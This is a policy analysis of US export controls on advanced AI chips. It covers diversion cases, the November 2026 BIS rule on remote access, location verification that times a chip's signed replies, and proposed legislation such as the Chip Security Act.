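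### Which remedy would have stopped each diversion?

The answers below are judgements about what would probably have happened, and several depend on allegations that no court has tested. "Newer rule" means a change to the text of the controls, such as a licence requirement for Malaysia, and "better enforcement" means using powers that BIS or its partners already had.

| Case | Newer rule | Better enforcement |
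|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Possibly | Probably |
| Hao Global | Unlikely | Probably |
| Florida, ALX and EarthMade | Possibly | Probably |
| Keelung | Unlikely | Partly |
| Singapore fraud case | Unclear | Unclear |
| Megaspeed: alleged shipments to China | Possibly | Probably |
| Megaspeed and Indosat: rentals | Yes, if suppliers knew the customers | No |
| Huawei's shell companies at TSMC | Probably | Possibly |
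| Sales to Chinese-owned subsidiaries, 2025–26 | Not needed | Yes, with a clear statement |

In the Supermicro case, a licence requirement would have given officials a reason to ask how the Southeast Asian buyer could use so many servers, but the false leases might have satisfied them. An inspector who chose servers at random and switched them on would have been much harder to deceive, and BIS needed no new rule to send one.

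Hao Global falsified its shipping papers, so it would probably have lied about a newer requirement too. The Florida, ALX and EarthMade routes ran through countries to which exports did not require a licence, and a licence requirement might have forced those exporters to apply or to lie at greater risk. But investigators had other clues, such as odd payments, and in Florida they stopped half of the known exports under the existing rules. In Keelung, where the accused included insiders and part of the route ran through Japan, Taiwanese officials still caught many of the servers.

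BIS could have restricted sales to Megaspeed long before November 2026, publicly or by letter. That would have made it harder for the company to obtain servers, whether it meant to rent them out or send them to China, but it would not have stopped other operators from renting chips to Chinese customers. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia provide roughly 80 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit in the new rule on remote access. Before that rule, such business was not a violation, so sellers had no duty to refuse it and inspectors had nothing to enforce.

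The TSMC case also supports updating the rules sooner. If BIS had introduced the January 2025 rule on foundries' customers two years earlier, Huawei's shell companies would have had to overcome the rule's presumption before TSMC made their chips.

Measured by computing power, the weakness seems to lie more in the rules than in their enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies had more than twice as much computing power through remote access as through smuggled chips, and most of that access was legal. Counting cases makes enforcement look like the bigger problem, because prosecutors bring cases only where someone may have broken a rule.

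## Would the November 2026 rule and chip location checks reduce diversion?

The rule that BIS issued on 19 November 2026 will probably limit rentals more than smuggling. It requires licences for many transactions that previously needed none, including shipments of advanced chips to Malaysian companies and large rentals to Chinese companies. Honest sellers will apply for a licence or stop selling. Smugglers were already breaking the law, so the rule affects them only where it makes lying harder. It may also bring them more customers by cutting off legal rentals. Chip location checks target smuggling, but they can't detect rentals.

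### What does the rule require?

Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, even if the seller believes the chip will stay there. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in them.

The rule exempts buyers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in the United States. In return, the exporter has to file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there can't.

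The control on data centres applies worldwide, but an exporter needs a licence only if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. Indirect access counts too, so an operator can't avoid the rule by renting to a broker that it knows will sublet to a company in Shenzhen. BIS will review these applications case by case, but a Chinese company that wants to own the chips in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. Approval is therefore easier to get for renting than for buying.

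BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that renting a chip over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule controls the movement and use of the chips themselves rather than declaring rental an export. An operator that starts serving large Chinese customers two years after buying its servers therefore needs a licence, even though the servers never move.

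This approach does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

Operators that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters much more to an operator that is still expanding than to one that already has all the servers it wants. Some shipments already on their way when the rule came out can go ahead if they finish by 21 December.

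BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. But a company like ByteDance could switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a chatbot. An inspector looking at the servers couldn't tell which task they were running, so enforcing the exemption will depend on the operator's records of what its customers run.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

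Dividing the limit by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can provide before the control applies.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit | Servers with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 (a Blackwell model) | About 36,000 | About 333 | 42 |

A Chinese developer can still do serious work below the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours to train the model underlying R1. That training would take about five months on 758 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, compared with about two months on the roughly 2,000 chips DeepSeek used. But that model dates from late 2024, and training a leading model now takes far more computing power.

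A developer could also rent from several operators and stay under the limit at each. To prevent this, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Training needs that kind of connection because the chips exchange data constantly, but a finished model can run at separate sites that answer different users.

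Splitting contracts would be a cumbersome way for Chinese companies to replace all the computing power they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's median estimate of that computing power was about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 16 billion TPP. Supplying that much would take about 1,350 separate data centres, each providing as much as the limit allows.

### What would the rule have caught?

The table gives the rule's likely effect on each known route. The last column lists ways around the rule that seem plausible but may not have been tried.

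| Route | What the rule adds | Does it depend on the seller's knowledge? | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front companies in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore | Official review before shipment | No | An unlisted country, or an American parent company |
| Small American companies that export with false papers | A licence requirement for the stated destination | No | Describing the servers as ordinary parts |
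| Shipments through Taiwan or Japan | Little | – | – |
| Large rentals to Chinese companies | A licence requirement worldwide | Yes | Smaller contracts, subletting or American data centres |
| Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad | Little, since they already needed a licence | No | Hidden ownership |
| Shell companies ordering from chip factories | Fewer ways to clear an unfamiliar designer | Partly | A shell company in an unlisted country |

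The rule will make smugglers' paperwork easier to check. Before it, an export filing that listed servers for Kuala Lumpur and claimed that no licence was required could look normal. Now the same filing is wrong unless the buyer is American or another exception applies, and customs officers could flag it automatically. Automatic flagging won't help if the filing describes the servers as generic computer parts, as prosecutors say Fanyue Gong's papers did in the Texas investigation.

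The exclusion for American companies could become a serious loophole. Hao Global, ALX, EarthMade and the Florida realtor were all based in the United States. A smuggler with a company like these could set up a Malaysian subsidiary, name it as the buyer and claim the exclusion, unless BIS interprets "headquarters" strictly. BIS would learn of the sale from the exporter's monthly report, but possibly not until the servers had left Malaysia. BIS could reduce the risk by limiting the exclusion to companies it has vetted, though this would bring back some of the paperwork the exclusion was meant to avoid.

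The rule's effect on rentals depends largely on where the data centre is. Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips would now need a licence simply because Indosat is an Indonesian company, and officials could ask who the tenant would be. If the same chips were going to a data centre in Japan, the supplier would need a licence only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the Chinese tenant. BIS expects suppliers to do "robust due diligence" on customers' direct and indirect owners, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. But a supplier can investigate only the tenants it hears about, and an operator may order the chips before it has signed any.

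The rule is also stricter about who can order chips from a factory such as TSMC. If an unfamiliar designer is in a country where the licence requirement applies, factories and packagers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that its product is a controlled AI chip. Singapore is now one of those countries, so a shell company there would find it harder to order chips on Huawei's behalf.

### Where could the trade move next?

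Smugglers could switch to countries where exports need no licence. The Keelung defendants allegedly sent servers through Japan, and prosecutors say a Japanese front company bought servers for Megaspeed. C4ADS found shipments to China through India. Neither Japan nor India is among the five countries.

The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so BIS doesn't have to draft another large package first. But smugglers can set up a company in weeks, and officials would have to notice the new route and be willing to offend the country it runs through. Adding Japan would be much harder for Washington than adding Malaysia, because Japan is an important partner in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

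Chinese developers may also train models in China and run them overseas, SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's firm, thinks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Running models overseas would fit the 12 million TPP limit because it is easier than training to divide between small sites. But training in China requires chips there, so a company that could no longer rent GB300s in Malaysia might buy smuggled ones. Legal H200s and Huawei's chips could meet part of the demand, depending on how many H200s Beijing lets in.

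The rule could therefore increase diversion while reducing China's total computing power. By ChinaTalk's estimates, smuggling would have to roughly triple to replace all the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. That seems unlikely because B300 servers already cost five or six times the American price. BIS could also soften the rule's effect by granting many of the licences.

### What do companies and governments object to?

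Companies object to being told that their past business may have been illegal, because they had relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions. Morrison Foerster suggests that they also comment on the 12 million TPP limit and how to count linked sites. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

The disruption has spread well beyond Chinese customers. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told buyers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some operators that rent to Chinese companies are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for similar projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Some of this business should resume once companies understand the rule and BIS starts granting licences, but BIS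 was already short of staff before these applications arrived.

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders are now reassessing projects that depend on Chinese demand. Developers could look for other customers, but some of these projects were probably designed around a particular Chinese tenant.

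The Malaysian government is cooperating to some extent. It told data centres to comply and planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the government was also preparing an advisory about blacklisted companies. Malaysia has good reason to help, because BIS says it will consider import restrictions and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion.

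Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But the rule exempts American buyers from the licence requirement for Malaysia and applies it to everyone else. Anwar can refuse to restrict a Chinese investor under Malaysian law, but that investor would still need an American licence to get Nvidia's best chips.

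People in Malaysia have also asked for clearer guidance on licensing (The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026)). This could be harder than usual to provide because BIS has to explain a rule that it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented in their experience.

### How can a signal's delay show where a chip is?

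Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, and no signal can go faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A server in a known place can therefore send a chip a message, time the reply and calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company has declared that its chip is in Johor, and a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply from it after 2 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip is at most 200 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 300 km. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre.

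Real replies take longer because signals follow indirect routes and wait at routers, and the chip needs time to prepare its reply. If these delays added 5 milliseconds, the calculated limit would rise from 200 km to 700 km, which still rules out China. Comparing replies to several servers narrows the area further.

The server also has to verify which chip replied. It sends an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware, a process called attestation. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. With attestation, that computer would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the extra delay would show that the chip was not in Johor.

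This would have been a much better test than the labels in the Supermicro case, because a non-working replica can carry a genuine serial number but can't produce a cryptographic signature.

### What can't a location check prove?

A fast reply can show that a chip is near the trusted server, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is congested. A 30-millisecond reply might come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor on a congested network. The server also has to be far enough from China for a fast reply to rule China out. A 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi wouldn't do so, because the border is less than 200 km away.

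Chips can't respond to location checks when they are switched off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing. This is a serious gap because smugglers often divert servers before anyone installs them. In Megaspeed's case, a missing response would not have shown whether the chips were in a Malaysian warehouse or in a Chinese laboratory without an internet connection. But if buyers had to get each chip online by a deadline, officials would know within months which chips to look for, without waiting for a journalist or a tip.

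A location check also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A chip in Johor returns the same result whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or a developer in Beijing, so the check can't help enforce the limit on remote access.

Finally, nobody can add the chips already in China to the system without their owners' cooperation. Somebody might also extract a chip's secret key, which would let another device answer the location checks from anywhere. But stealing keys from thousands of chips would be much harder than printing thousands of labels, and the checks can still be useful if they make smuggling more expensive.

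### Which checks could BIS introduce soon?

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that BIS could introduce in about a year. Their effectiveness ratings are below, with the main limitation of each check.

| Method | Effectiveness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through shipping documents | Low | Smugglers can forge documents |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and replicas can fool inspectors |
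| Remote video inspection | Medium | Operators can stage or fake the video |
| Request to return a random chip | High | Interrupts the buyer's work |
| Timing a chip's reply | High | Doesn't cover shipping and storage |
| Stricter checks on a buyer's ownership | Medium | Work only before the sale |
| Audit of the computing power a cloud provider supplies | Medium | Needs access to the provider's records |

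They recommend combining the methods. Timing checks could run continuously, and a missing or suspicious reply would lead to a video inspection or a visit. In response to the Supermicro case, they also recommend that visiting inspectors confirm the identities of the people they meet, test that the equipment works and look for tampered labels.

In a random return request, a less familiar method, an exporter or official picks a serial number and gives the buyer a short time to send back that exact chip, so the buyer couldn't substitute another. If a buyer had sent a fifth of its chips to China, ten random requests would include at least one missing chip about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The method suits single chips and servers better than liquid-cooled racks, which are hard to take apart.

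BIS couldn't do all this with its own staff, so Avellar and Grunewald want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the work. No accreditation system exists yet. BIS would also have to prevent sellers from picking lenient auditors, as allegedly happened at Supermicro. It could assign auditors itself and pay them from a fee on exporters, though Congress might have to change the law that restricts such fees.

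Inspectors also need a list of the chips they should find. Ordinary recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but data centres with validated end-user status must keep them and report twice a year. Extending this duty to every large buyer would be a modest change and would make nearly all the other checks more useful.

### Would the Chip Security Act make location checks compulsory?

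The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before export. As introduced, it would give Commerce 180 days to put the requirement into effect. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

The bill had not taken effect by September 2026. That month, Avellar and Grunewald wrote that exporters could run timing checks voluntarily or BIS could require them as a condition of export. They called the method new to export controls, though the technology already exists.

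Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can help customers locate their chips. But Nvidia has presented such monitoring as optional, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. Such software could still help an honest operator notice a theft, or help a server maker show that it had checked on a customer.

Compulsory checks might reduce Nvidia's sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Buyers in other countries may also dislike a chip that reports its location to an American company. A check that only measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply needs no access to the customer's data and can't switch the chip off, so it is much less intrusive than critics may fear. Customers would still have to trust that later software updates wouldn't add other functions.

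BIS may be able to start requiring location checks without the bill. It can attach conditions to licences, which most non-American buyers in the five countries have needed since November 2026. It could therefore require checks for new chips in Malaysia while Congress is still debating. Licence conditions would not cover American-owned buyers under the exclusion or buyers in countries such as Japan, so a law would still close a large gap.

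### Should Congress write the controls into law?

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending in December. The bill would give the government explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. This would strengthen BIS's position if a company cited the 2009 and 2014 opinions to challenge the November rule in court. The bill could also let BIS restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres inside the United States.

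However, the bill would authorise controls but not require BIS to write them. BIS issued the November rule without this law. Clearer authority might have removed one excuse for the three-year delay over cloud rentals, but it would not have set a deadline.

Congress could instead set a minimum level of control. In December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons proposed the SAFE Chips Act, which would make Commerce spend 30 months denying licences for chips more powerful than those China could already get. Days later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Such a law would have blocked those sales.

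A minimum of this kind protects against deliberate loosening of the controls, but it doesn't keep them up to date, because officials could meet the minimum while ignoring new chips, companies and routes. It would also take away a bargaining tool. The administration suspended the Affiliates Rule to get China to suspend its restrictions on rare earths, and it could not have made that offer so quickly if Congress had to vote first. Some supporters of the controls would see this as an advantage, since they don't want security rules traded for minerals.

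Congress has tried limiting officials' freedom before. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 made the president notify Congress and wait 180 days before raising the speed above which computers needed review before export to countries such as China. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. A TPP limit written into law could become outdated in the same way, and amending it would require a majority in both houses. Congress could more safely write the purpose of the control and a minimum standard into law and leave the technical measure to BIS.

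### Would scheduled reviews help?

An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June includes a "sense of Congress" clause stating that the United States "should continue to update its export controls". Such a clause expresses an opinion and is not binding. A useful requirement would need to set a date, name a responsible official and require answers to specific questions.

People who want frequent reviews in order to tighten the controls may not get stricter rules. The Clinton administration promised to review the computer export limits every six months, and officials raised them repeatedly between 1999 and 2002 because faster machines had become widely available. Scheduled reviews of AI chips could also loosen the controls, especially when companies have newer products to sell in China, though loosening them may be the right decision in some cases.

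Reviews also take up staff time, and buyers who know the date in advance can stockpile before it. Congress could reduce stockpiling by scheduling the reviews but not the new rules. For example, it could require BIS to report known gaps every October but let it close them at any time without warning.

The report should name each gap and state whether BIS plans to close it, accepts it for a stated reason or needs more evidence. BIS could have answered this way about cloud rentals in 2024. A public list would also help buyers find the gaps, so BIS would probably have to give Congress the most sensitive parts in private. Exporters would then learn less about which customers to avoid, unless BIS warned them directly.
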